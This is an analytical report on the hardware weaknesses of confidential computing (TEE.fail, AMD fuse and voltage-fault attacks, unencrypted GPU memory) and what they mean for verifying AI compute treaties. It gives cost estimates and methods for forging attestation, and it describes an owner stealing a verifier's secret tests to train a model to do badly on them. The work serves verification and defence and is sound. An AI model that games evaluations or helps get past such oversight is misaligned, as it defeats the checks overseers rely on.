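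They then attacked two blockchain systems that were in use. BuilderNet, which relies on TDX, handles millions of dollars a month, and a dishonest operator could have traded ahead of its users without detection. On Secret, which relies on SGX, the researchers read a private key directly from a protected program, without the attestation key, and this gave them the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's signing software would not have prevented the attack on Secret.

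### From $170,000 to under $1,000

Chuang and colleagues compare their $1,000 equipment with an earlier figure of about $170,000 for a memory interposer set-up, which they call a vast overestimate. That figure comes from a 2019 market survey by Lee and colleagues and was the purchase price of the most capable of the three instruments they priced. The other two could be rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so an attacker who needed an instrument for only a month could have had one for less than a twentieth of $170,000. The $1,000 equipment is cheaper than the purchase price by a factor of 170, but cheaper than the lower monthly rental by a factor of only 6.5.

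Lee and colleagues wrote that the $170,000 cost might put off the general public but was manageable for an attacker with a strong motive. Some blockchain projects that depend on TEEs were more optimistic, and argued that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

Part of the fall in cost came from a change in what the attackers were trying to record. Lee and colleagues followed a program's memory addresses over a long period. On the memory they describe, the addresses alone come to 4.47 GiB a second, and the $170,000 instrument would fill its 64 GiB of storage in about 14 seconds. TEE.fail needed only the traffic from a single signing operation, on one of the machine's sixteen or more memory channels, and an obsolete logic analyser designed for other work could capture that. The price of the $170,000 instrument was therefore good evidence of the cost of the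 earlier attack, but weak evidence of the cost of the next one.

Moving to faster memory did not make reading it more expensive. WireTap listed higher bus speeds among the possible defences, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail appeared within weeks of WireTap's publication and attacked DDR5, which is faster than DDR4, with equipment in the same price range.

The prices also leave out people's time. TEE.fail has six authors, and if each had spent a year on it at $200,000, the labour would have cost $1.2 million, more than a thousand times as much as the parts. That is close to the budget RAND gives for an OC3 operation, the level of a crime syndicate. The claim that anyone can do this for $1,000 reasonably describes the cost of copying the published attack now, but not the cost of inventing it.

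A published price is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the attack costs a competent attacker who has read the paper. It sets no lower limit, because state laboratories generally don't publish their methods as universities do, and the owner of the declared site may already have something cheaper or quicker. Prices also tend to fall over the life of a server, as laboratories sell their old instruments. For an agreement meant to last ten years, a verifier would need some reason, beyond the lack of a cheap published attack, to think that attacks will stay expensive. The memory bus on current chips provides no such reason, because anyone who can connect to its wires can read the ciphertexts.

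### What only a new processor can fix

The encryption engine is part of the CPU's circuitry. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the engine on existing chips through microcode, the low-level code it uses to correct many other faults. Encryption that varies with each write would therefore need a new chip, as would proper replay protection for large memories. Hiding the addresses would also need new memory modules, which would have to decrypt them.

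Intel might still be able to make the attestation key much harder to extract from existing machines by rewriting its signing software. WireTap suggests putting more random data into each encrypted block and encrypting the signature inside the attestation report. This would help a treaty verifier more than most customers, because the verifier depends so heavily on that one key. But every other program in protected memory would need similar care, as the attack on Secret illustrates, and randomness does not stop someone from putting old data back. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail lists no updates.

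By early December 2026, neither Intel nor AMD had announced a server processor that encrypts large memories non-deterministically or protects them against physical replay. Intel's technical paper from April still lists no replay protection in either mode. *TEE Anchor*, written in September, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic, partly because Intel discontinued the original SGX design for performance reasons.

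AMD's EPYC 9006 processors, code-named Venice, may partly address this problem. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among their security features, but neither its table nor StorageReview's launch coverage, which repeats the phrase, explains which attacks are meant. The phrase could refer to memory interposers, but it could equally mean only that AMD made the chip harder to disturb through its power supply, and the table mentions no new encryption mode. Until AMD publishes the design and outsiders have tried an interposer on it, a verifier has no grounds for treating Venice as a fix.

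Very few servers could have benefited by then anyway. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD planned to launch the 256-core model in the last quarter of 2026 and to have the full range on sale in 2027. That model uses a new socket, so an owner upgrading existing servers would have to replace the motherboards too. At the declared site, that means replacing 1,250 motherboards and 2,500 processors. The 10,000 GPUs, which probably cost far more, could in principle stay.

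## Unencrypted memory inside the GPU package

The 2025 attacks reached the CPU's data through removable memory modules. An H100 instead keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same sealed package. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026), a study of what slows GPUs down in confidential mode, describes the data in HBM as plaintext. An attacker who could connect to the wiring would be able to read it without building a ciphertext dictionary or finding a key.

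### How a job reaches the GPU's memory

Confidential mode begins with a reset. According to Nertney, the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the last user's data. It then sets aside a compute protected region, the part of HBM that will hold the user's code and data. NVIDIA adapted the idea from an older feature of its graphics chips that also guards against the computer's owner, by preventing the owner from recording copy-protected films as they play.

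The job starts in the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the program and its data and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the GPU can read. A copy engine, a GPU circuit that moves data, fetches them across PCIe, checks that they haven't been altered, decrypts them and writes them to the protected region. The processing cores then work on the plaintext at full speed, and a copy engine encrypts the results before they leave the GPU.

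Inside the GPU, the data is protected by rules about which circuits can reach it. One firewall blocks the CPU from accessing the protected region, and another blocks other GPUs. Once a processing core has used the region, it can't write anywhere else, and trying to do so causes a fault. The copy engines can write outside the region, but their hardware encrypts whatever they copy out.

Gu and colleagues tested a related barrier by trying to read the roughly 4.2 million control fields that an H100 exposes to its host. About 8% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 fields did with it on. NVIDIA does not publish what these fields are for, so the researchers could not say whether they matter and called on the company to explain them.

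None of these rules would stop someone who had connected directly to the wires between the GPU and its memory, because they restrict only access that goes through the GPU's circuits.

### Why designers left it in the clear

One reason is speed. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so their makers work hard to increase memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's newest GPU generation, Rubin, has a peak memory bandwidth of 22 TB a second, compared with 256 GB a second for its PCIe connection. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so keeping up with Rubin's memory would mean processing about 1.4 trillion blocks a second. An encryption engine that finished one block per cycle at 2 GHz would process 2 billion blocks a second, so the chip would need nearly 700 engines, which would take up space and use power.

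That is a lot of circuitry, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3,600 GB a second, about a sixth of the memory's rate, and NVIDIA has encrypted links of this kind in hardware since Blackwell. Detecting altered or replayed data would add more overhead. Yang and Jog note that Intel's original SGX used 25% of its protected memory for counters and check values. On an 80 GB H100, the same proportion would take 20 GB, and fetching the extra data would use some of the memory bandwidth. Newer designs have less overhead, but none eliminates it.

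Leaving HBM unencrypted keeps the performance loss from confidential mode small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that throughput fell by 1% to 7.5% in tests of a large language model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The company attributes the loss to submitting jobs securely and moving data between the CPU and GPU. Customers might not accept a much larger loss to guard against an attack that they don't expect their cloud provider to attempt.

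The other reason is that the wiring is hard to reach. Yang and Jog trace this argument to Graviton, a 2018 research design for GPU TEEs, which assumed that memory inside the package would be extremely hard to snoop on or tamper with. Later designs adopted the assumption, and some rely on it even more. Yang and Jog's own design, for example, stores some of the values that control encryption between the CPU and GPU unencrypted in HBM. In simulation, this makes certain memory-heavy programs run 2.2 times as fast on average. If someone did find a way into HBM, designs like this would put the encryption between the CPU and GPU at risk, as well as the contents of the memory.

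The assumption is that no relevant attacker will pay to open a package and tap or alter a working memory stack, and NVIDIA has been fairly open about relying on it. *The Developer's View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100* (Nertney, 2023), a talk for developers, lists an interposer on HBM among "hypothetical physical attacks" and marks it as unmitigated, both for reading a customer's data and for corrupting it. "Hypothetical" is a fair description for a cloud customer, but the owner of the declared site can decide whether to carry out the attack.

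NVIDIA's customers have had to make a similar assumption about some wiring outside the package. On Hopper servers that join eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, the links between GPUs are unencrypted. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent agrees that a physical attacker could compromise data on these links, but suggests that equipment for reading NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to obtain. A state could try to build its own. The owner of a site with Hopper GPUs might therefore read some of the data passing between GPUs without opening any package.

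### Whether newer chips encrypt HBM

NVIDIA's confidential computing release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory DRAM", which sits on the circuit board outside the GPU package. The notes list no such encryption for the B200, the Blackwell chip with HBM, or for Hopper. NVIDIA seems to encrypt only memory outside the package, as AMD does for its CPUs.

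| Chip | Where the memory is | Is the memory encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | In the package | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | On the circuit board | Yes |
| B200 (Blackwell) | In the package | Probably not |
| Rubin | In the package | Not established |
| AMD MI455X | In the package | Not established |

Like the release notes, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) suggests that the B200 does not encrypt its main memory. It presents encryption of the links between GPUs and a faster way to encrypt PCIe traffic as Blackwell improvements, and NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise main memory encryption too if it had added it. The paper leaves "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope for both generations.

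NVIDIA's public wording leaves it unclear whether Rubin encrypts its HBM. The company promises that the rack-sized Vera Rubin system protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean that Rubin encrypts the HBM or that it protects plaintext with access rules, as the H100 does. Yang and Jog say that current NVIDIA confidential computing treats HBM as trusted, and cite the Rubin launch announcement in support, so they evidently expect no change.

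It is also unclear whether AMD's competing chip encrypts its memory. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly* lists a hardware root of trust and a TEE that extends to connected devices, and AMD (2026) advertises "advanced security" for the whole MI400 series, but neither confirms memory encryption. A government negotiating an agreement could ask both companies, and should also ask whether any encryption detects altered and replayed data. NVIDIA's one-sentence statement about the RTX PRO 6000 doesn't specify whether its encryption does.

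### What a laboratory would face

Chip and memory makers run failure-analysis laboratories, which open faulty packages to find out what went wrong. These laboratories have tools for removing packaging, imaging buried layers and cutting or adding tiny connections. A state could buy the tools and hire people who know how to use them. But failure analysis can often be done on a dead chip, whereas someone attacking HBM needs the chip to keep working afterwards.

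More than 5,000 data wires connect the H100's five memory stacks to the GPU. These wires run for a few millimetres through a layer of silicon underneath the GPU and the stacks, so removing the lid doesn't expose them. Attaching anything to a wire also disturbs its signal. The GPU can draw up to 700 watts and will overheat unless the laboratory finds a way to cool it with the package open. Gu and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of scope and warn that it has a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon.

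An attacker would need many connections to read everything, because the GPU spreads its data across all the memory channels. Each stack on an H100 has 16 channels, 80 in all, so a tap on one would capture roughly an eightieth of the traffic. Altering data is harder than reading it, because the attacker has to override a signal at the right moment or replace part of the memory with something it controls. The memory's error correction would detect clumsy changes, but it uses no secret key, so a careful attacker could calculate the matching correction bits.

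No public estimate gives the cost of doing this. An operation in RAND's OC4 category, with 100 people, a year and $10 million, could probably make a serious attempt, but this judgement is based on the size of the team and is weak evidence that the attempt would succeed. The cost per chip may matter more than the fixed cost. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and one attempt in five leaves a working GPU with a working tap. To tap 1,000 GPUs, a tenth of the declared site, the owner would have to open 5,000 packages and would ruin 4,000 GPUs worth $120 million. It would also have to explain the missing 4,000 to the verifier. If it needed only one tapped GPU, it would use up about five, worth $150,000.

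A patient owner might be able to get the data without reading the memory inside the package. The hypothetical attacks in Nertney's list also include measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and disturbing the chip so that it makes errors. He also marks as unmitigated the threat that an owner could use such measurements to extract the temporary keys that protect a customer's session. With those keys, the owner could decrypt data as it crossed PCIe, before it reached HBM, and perhaps insert its own commands. The keys change with each session, so the owner would have to extract them again each time.

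Software can sometimes disturb memory too. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the rows beside it. Researchers have done this on a graphics card with memory chips outside the package, but Yang and Jog found no established case on the HBM of a data-centre GPU.

No one has publicly demonstrated a tap on the HBM of a working data-centre GPU. This is some evidence that the attack is hard, and it means the owner has no published method to copy, but it is weaker evidence about what a state laboratory could do. University researchers tend to choose attacks they can afford to repeat, and a single ruined GPU would cost $30,000, 30 times as much as the equipment for TEE.fail. They also had little reason to open a GPU when they could defeat its attestation through the CPU. Until TEE.fail, no one had publicly demonstrated such an attack on DDR5 either.

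### Whether access to HBM would help the owner cheat

The owner gains nothing by reading its own data from HBM, because it already has that data on disk. Most of what passes through HBM at the declared site is probably the owner's data, so the weakness that would worry a cloud customer most is often irrelevant to a treaty verifier.

An owner that wants to read other people's data, by contrast, might need to tap only one GPU, so the high failure rate in the laboratory would matter much less. For example, a verifier might send confidential questions to test whether a model has dangerous abilities that the owner has not declared. The questions sit unencrypted in HBM while the model answers them. An owner that learned them could train the model to do badly on that test, and the advantage would last until the verifier wrote new questions. A foreign company that ran its own model at the site could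 have the model stolen in the same way. However, a tap on a single channel would capture only fragments, and a model too large for one GPU would be spread over several packages.

Altering code or data is the direct threat to truthful reports. The GPU's report does not cover the program or model, and NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". Repeating it would not help much, because the GPU would only measure its firmware again. An owner that could write to HBM might replace an approved model's weights with those of an undeclared one, or change the model's answers during a test, while the CPU and GPU kept producing genuine reports.

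Planting a training program in HBM would not be enough to train an undeclared model on GPUs that were supposed to be answering users' requests. The program would also need a steady supply of data and a way to send out its results, and the access rules that protect a cloud customer would confine it. It couldn't write outside the protected region, and the copy engines would encrypt its output with keys shared with the approved software on the CPU. The owner would have to carry the data in and out through its own taps or take control of the CPU's software as well. Changing the answers to a test seems more practical, because the owner would need to tamper only with the GPUs that run the test, provided it can predict which ones those will be.

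An owner that controlled the CPU's software would have little need to attack HBM, because the verifier's questions pass through the confidential virtual machine on their way to the GPU. With a forged Intel report, the owner could pass off an ordinary computer as an approved machine and have the verifier send its questions there. It could also run anything it wanted on its GPUs. TEE.fail makes this possible at low cost, with reusable equipment and without destroying the server. To cover a tenth of the declared site, the owner would need to attack 125 servers through their CPUs or 1,000 GPU packages through HBM.

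The comparison is closer if the servers use AMD processors, because there TEE.fail extracts only the approved software's own keys. The owner might be able to use those keys to impersonate that software to the verifier. None of the three 2025 attacks altered the contents of DDR5 memory, which would be the CPU equivalent of writing to HBM. But the owner can unplug a DDR5 module and fit a device behind it without risking the processor, so DDR5 is probably still the cheaper place to start.

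That could change if Intel or AMD shipped a CPU with memory that resisted interposers. The owner would then have more reason to pay for attacks on HBM, especially to steal a verifier's tests, where even one success would be useful. An agreement that required better CPU memory protection should therefore also require either encrypted, tamper-detecting GPU memory or that the verifier replace its secret tests often enough that a stolen set soon loses its value.

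## Secret keys stored in the silicon and the cost of extracting them

TEE.fail took Intel's attestation key from main memory, but AMD's Secure Processor and NVIDIA's GPUs keep their keys on the chip, so an owner who wants to forge their reports has to extract a secret from the silicon. The reward is greater, though, because all of an AMD chip's attestation keys come from one number that nobody can replace. Whoever learns that number can forge the chip's reports for as long as verifiers accept them.

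### From the fuses to the attestation key

Manufacturing gives every chip of a model the same circuits, so the maker has to add each chip's secret afterwards. It writes the secret into one-time-programmable memory, which holds its contents without power. Some chips use fuses, which a strong current breaks. Others use antifuses, in which a high voltage punches a conducting path through a thin layer of insulation. Either way, a bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back.

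*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that the root secret, or "seed", takes up 32 bytes of fuses on AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan. When the chip powers on, the Secure Processor runs the boot ROM, a small program built into the circuitry that can't be changed after manufacture. The boot ROM copies the seed and then blocks further reads of those fuses until the next power cycle. Later firmware receives only a value derived from the seed.

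Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the derivation. Each part of the firmware has a security version number between 0 and 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious flaw. For firmware with version number v, the boot ROM computes

value passed on = the seed, hashed 255 − v times

Suppose the highest version number were 5 instead of 255, and write H for the hash function:

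| Firmware version | Value it receives |
|---|---|
| 5 | seed |
| 4 | H(seed) |
| 3 | H(H(seed)) |
| 2 | H(H(H(seed))) |

Someone who takes control of version 2 can hash its value again to get the values for versions 1 and 0, but can't reverse a hash to get the value for version 3. AMD can therefore release version 3 with the flaw fixed, and verifiers can reject version 2 keys. The chip repeats the process for the other parts of its firmware and turns the final value into the attestation key.

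This works only while the seed stays secret. Someone who has the seed can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. A firmware update changes how many times the chip hashes the seed but not the seed itself, so it can't lock that person out. AMD could revoke the chip's certificates, but then the verifier could no longer use the chip.

Firmware with the highest version number also receives the seed unhashed. AMD would have no reason to release such firmware, but an attacker who can make the chip run unauthorised firmware can give that firmware any version number.

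### What published attacks have cost

The table lists five published attacks on chips' root secrets or one-time memory, roughly in order of cost. Two targeted AMD server processors and three targeted the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller (a small, simple computer on one chip) that Raspberry Pi designed to resist such attacks.

| Attack | Equipment | Time for each chip | Does the chip still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
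| Firmware flaws, AMD Milan | The server itself | At most a few hundred restarts | Yes, with altered fuses |
| Voltage faults, AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | About $42 | Under 4 hours to prepare, then 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average | Yes |
| Home-built laser, original RP2350 | Under €1,000 | Not reported | Yes, with its package ground open |
| Professional laser, hardened RP2350 | About $250,000 | As little as 5 seconds after preparation and calibration | Yes, with its package open |
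| Ion beam, RP2350 | About $200 an hour rented, or several hundred thousand dollars to buy | 1 to 2 days | No |

### Extracting Milan's seed by software alone

Shen and Qin extracted the seed without opening the server by combining two flaws. One was in how Milan checks encrypted firmware. AMD signed the firmware in its encrypted form, and the chip did not check the decrypted result. Every Milan chip also shares the key that protects the decryption process. By interfering with the decryption, Shen and Qin could make the Secure Processor run their own code while AMD's signature remained valid. The search this required took a few minutes on average.

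AMD had disclosed this flaw without details in 2021 and contained it by raising the firmware version number. An owner can still reinstall the old firmware, because Milan's boot ROM can't be changed and accepts old versions. But code that runs this way receives only the value for the lowest version number, and verifiers can reject the resulting keys.

The flaw in Milan's fuse controller defeated that containment. After start-up, the chip blocks reads of the seed's fuses but not writes. Shen and Qin found that an attacker could write to other fuses so that the chip accepted the attacker's signing key instead of AMD's, then load firmware numbered 255 and receive the seed. Alternatively, the attacker could burn the seed's bits one at a time and check the attestation key after each. If the key didn't change, the bit was already a 1. This leaves every bit set to 1, so the chip can no longer produce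 its original key, but the attacker can produce it on any computer. Both methods permanently alter the fuses, which an inspector with the right tools might be able to detect.

Finding these flaws took skilled reverse engineering because AMD publishes little about the hardware. Copying the attack is much easier because Shen and Qin have released working code.

AMD told Asad and colleagues in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. They also describe the initial flaw as patched. That is true of current firmware, but the patch doesn't help if the owner can reinstall the old version. AMD's containment relied on the seed staying secret, and the attack reveals the seed. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't apply either, because SEV-SNP is supposed to resist a hostile host that tampers with firmware.

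If the declared site used Milan processors, its owner could forge reports for all 1,250 servers without fitting any interposers. Requiring recent firmware would not help the verifier, because the owner could forge the version number too. The verifier would have to reject all reports from Milan processors, which it could do because AMD signs each processor generation's certificates under a different root key.

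The site would probably have newer processors. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks this way of running code. Shen and Qin's results don't establish whether those chips protect their fuses against writing. If the fuses are unprotected, another way of running code on the Secure Processor, such as the one in AMD's August 2026 bulletin, might be enough to expose the seed.

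### Voltage faults on AMD's Secure Processor

A fault attack briefly pushes a chip outside its normal operating conditions so that it makes an error. If the error occurs while the chip is checking a signature, it may accept firmware it should have rejected. Buhren and Krachenfels did this to AMD's boot ROM by lowering the supply voltage for an instant. They used a $30 microcontroller to control the voltage through wires on the motherboard, and a $12 programmer to replace the firmware.

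The success rate ranged from one in 800 attempts to one in 500, depending on the processor. A failed attempt required only a restart, and the equipment could make about 1,100 attempts an hour unattended. Once Buhren and Krachenfels had their firmware running with version number 255, they obtained the seed of a Zen 3 chip, the same design as Milan, and computed valid keys for every firmware version.

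Anyone with physical access could therefore extract Milan's seed five years before Shen and Qin found their software route. The owner of the declared site has physical access anyway, so for them the software route mainly saves labour. Suppose the voltage-fault attack took four hours of preparation and 46.5 minutes to run on each server. Forging reports for 125 servers, a tenth of the site, would take one technician about 600 hours, or 15 weeks' work. The software attack could run on all 125 at once.

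AMD acknowledged the voltage attack, which falls under its exclusion of physical attacks, but made no official statement. The experiments did not test chips later than Zen 3, so they don't show whether those chips resist the attack. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest adding circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, like those common in modern smartcards, and mention a design that NVIDIA has patented. But they caution that a given detector might miss some disturbances, and that electromagnetic pulses can also cause faults.

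### The Raspberry Pi challenge

The RP2350 has such detectors. According to the security company IOActive, two independent firms tested them and the chip's secure boot for months before the chip's release in August 2024. Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 to the first person to recover a secret from the chip's one-time memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

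Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a team the company had hired to test the chip. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe all five in *Security through Transparency*. Three of the winners were individuals. Aedan Cullen timed a power cut to the one-time memory so that the chip misread its security settings. Marius Muench spent several months on an attack that lowered the supply voltage to make the chip skip a single instruction. Kévin Courdesses avoided the voltage detectors with a laser, which can cause an error in one small part of the chip. He built the laser system himself, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such systems at less than €1,000.

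Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked, and how costly and complex a laser attack would be. The company knew its own chip well and had paid for outside testing. A treaty verifier estimating the cost of attacking an AMD or NVIDIA chip would know much less.

Raspberry Pi's next revision of the chip strengthened the boot ROM and fixed the problem with the memory's power supply. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used a laser to recover a secret from this version too, with the detectors at their most sensitive setting. Plin was an intern at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. About 55 hours of imaging the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch narrowed down where to aim, so the laser scan for vulnerable spots had to cover only 0.006% of the chip's logic.

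The chip stores its instruction to disable debugging in eight copies, so damage to a few has no effect. But one unduplicated register could override all eight, and Plin used a laser to change it. This turned debugging back on, which let Plin read the secret. The result comes from a single chip, so it doesn't give a reliable success rate.

Plin's equipment cost more than 200 times as much as a home-built laser system. This suggests that the hardening made the chip more expensive to attack, but the comparison is rough because Plin worked in a professional laboratory and wasn't looking for the cheapest method.

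### Measuring power and emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it handles. An attacker can record them while the chip uses a secret key and look for patterns, usually by comparing many recordings. The equipment can be fairly cheap and the attack leaves the chip intact, but the analysis takes skill, and the number of recordings needed varies enormously between chips.

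At the rate at which Buhren and Krachenfels restarted AMD's Secure Processor, the owner of the declared site could record the boot ROM handling the seed about 26,000 times a day. However, the boot ROM does the same calculation on the same seed every time, and the most powerful statistical methods need the secret to be combined with known data that changes. Attestation report signing is a better target, because the owner can request as many different reports as it likes. A successful attack on the signing would reveal the attestation key for only one firmware version, so the owner would have to repeat the work after each update that raised the version number.

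Designers can do a lot to prevent such attacks. Raspberry Pi held a second competition, this time for power-measurement attacks on the RP2350's encryption, which splits sensitive values into random components and shuffles its memory accesses. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, and that the company was removing the shuffling to make the task easier. This is encouraging, but the fault attacks on the same chip also took some entrants months, and a state laboratory would not have entered the competition.

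### Reading the fuses in a laboratory

An attacker can also open the chip and read the stored bits directly. This is fairly easy with older fuses, because the break is visible under a microscope. Modern antifuses are much harder to read, because the insulating layer can be only about a nanometre thick and a normal scanning electron microscope can't show whether it has broken down. Suppliers have described the stored bits as virtually impossible to detect.

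Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues estimate in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) that imaging a 256-bit key one bit at a time with a more powerful microscope would cost more than $500,000. Their cheaper method, which won IOActive one of the Raspberry Pi prizes, was to remove the layers above the antifuses and scan the whole memory with an ion beam, which deposits electric charge. The charge drains away through antifuses that hold a 1 but not through those that hold a 0, so the two look different in the image.

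The white paper *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on practice chips. It cites a university laboratory that charges $200 an hour for the machine and $165 an hour for an operator, so an eight-hour day costs about $2,900. The attack destroys the chip and has a small chance of damaging it before the bits are readable, so the researchers expect an attacker to obtain several samples.

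*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places ion-beam work in its nation-state tier, but at these prices a small company could afford some of it.

The method reads memory cells in pairs and shows only whether at least one cell in each pair holds a 1. That is enough to recover a secret if the other cell in each pair is always blank. But if a random 256-bit secret filled both cells of 128 pairs, about 32 pairs would read as 0, which reveals both bits. The other 96 would each have three possible values, leaving the attacker about 152 bits to guess, which is far too many. Raspberry Pi says extra work on each bit might separate the pairs. Zonenberg and colleagues demonstrated the method only on the RP2350, which has fairly large features by current standards.

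Even after destroying a processor to extract its seed, the owner of the declared site could sign reports in that processor's name on another computer and put a replacement in the server. If the method worked on a modern server processor, and each processor cost $10,000 and took one laboratory day, extracting the seeds of 125 processors would cost about $1.6 million, assuming none failed. A state could easily afford this, but it would have to obtain 125 replacements without the verifier noticing, and an inspector who checked the markings on the processors might find the substitution.

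### Would these attacks work on an AI accelerator?

NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the same basic arrangement of a fused secret, a fixed boot program and signed firmware. In *Part II*, a study of how to build AI chips that can prove what they have been used for, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that secure boot makes firmware harder to bypass but does not fully resist physical attack. None of the published attacks above extracted a GPU's secret, however, and some would transfer to GPUs better than others.

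Milan's flaws were specific mistakes by AMD and are weak evidence about whether NVIDIA made similar ones, but they show that such mistakes can survive for years in a major vendor's security hardware. Voltage faults may carry over more directly to NVIDIA's GPUs, since a GPU also gets its power through the circuit board. NVIDIA's patent shows that the company has considered the problem, but not that its chips contain the detector it describes.

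Laser attacks would be harder. A modern GPU's transistors are much smaller than the RP2350's, so a laser spot of the same size would disturb many more of them at once. Plin also prepared the attack by running test programs on the RP2350, which lets its owner install firmware. NVIDIA's security processor accepts only NVIDIA's firmware, so an attacker would have less feedback about what each pulse did. However, lasers have worked on chips more complex than microcontrollers. The 2021 survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* describes a 2017 attack that bypassed secure boot on a 1.4 GHz smartphone processor after the researchers opened its package.

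The owner might not need the GPU's secret, since one CPU key can cover the eight GPUs in a server. A GPU's own key would be useful if the owner wanted to switch off that GPU's confidential mode, or move it to a secret site, while a computer kept sending reports as if from that GPU. To do this for a tenth of the site, the owner would have to extract secrets from 1,000 GPUs without destroying them. Petrie and Aarne want such hardware to withstand every non-invasive attack, because those are the ones an owner could repeat across many chips.

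### Scoring an attack as smartcard evaluators do

The smartcard industry has a method for rating how hard an attack is, which evaluators call its "attack potential". *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the version used for European certificates. This version assigns points for the time an attack takes, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the design, the number of chips they need and their equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, explains that the smartcard method has its own points tables and rates an attack in separate phases.

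The identification phase covers working out the attack, and the exploitation phase covers repeating it on another chip. These correspond roughly to the declared site owner's fixed cost and cost per chip.

As an example, the table below scores the voltage attack on AMD's processors, using points from a 2013 edition of the method by the Joint Interpretation Library, the European group that developed it. ENISA updated its document in December 2025, so an official score today could differ. Buhren and Krachenfels don't say how long their research took, so the table assumes more than a month.

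| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1 | Standard | 2 |
| **Total** | | **11** | | **7** |

The attack scores 18, which is "basic" in the 2013 edition. That band covers 16 to 20 points, followed by "enhanced-basic" at 21 to 24, "moderate" at 25 to 30 and "high" at 31 or more. The original research arguably needed several kinds of expert, which would add two points and still leave the attack in the "basic" band. A smartcard open to an attack this easy would fall well short of the top rating.

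iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for secure chips, names the top rating AVA_VAN.5 and matches it to "high" attack potential. To earn it, a chip has to withstand every attack the evaluators can find that scores below the "high" band. The rating doesn't cover a state laboratory. "High" begins at 31 points and has no upper limit, while the hardest conceivable attack would score more than 60. A chip could earn the certificate even if its evaluators knew of an attack worth 35 points, and a state could pay for that attack. The time scale also stops at "more than a month", so two months and five years earn the same points. RAND's OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, goes far beyond what the scale can distinguish.

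Certified chips have been broken with much less effort. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an independent specialist, told the Black Hat security conference that he had extracted secrets from an Infineon SLE 66 security chip by placing a probe on its internal wiring. The SLE 66 family held high-level security certificates, and the work had taken him about six months. Eurosmart (2024), a digital security industry association, warns that a state will "take the time and have the means" to examine each design of the EU's digital identity wallet. Eurosmart's members sell certified chips and have an interest in stricter rules, but the warning applies at least as well to a design that protects a treaty.

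## What a state would gain by breaking a compute agreement

Whether a state would pay for any of these attacks depends on the value of the extra computing it could hide. This is usually much less than the value of its whole AI programme, because many agreements would let it keep a large part of that programme. The owner of the declared site can already use its 10,000 GPUs openly for approved work. If it forged reports for 125 servers, it would gain 1,000 GPUs for prohibited work but lose the approved work those GPUs would otherwise have done.

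### How far 1% of a data centre goes

Gloria Z gives an example of how little computing a violation might need. All 10,000 GPUs at a data centre seem to be busy with approved work, but the operator secretly uses 1% of the computing for something else. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of an H100, then

100 GPUs × 10^15 operations a second = 10^17 operations a second

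10^24 operations ÷ 10^17 operations a second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The 10^24 limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would prohibit larger training runs. At the declared site, 100 GPUs would occupy only 13 of the 1,250 servers.

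Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training: one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long the declared site would take to reach each limit.

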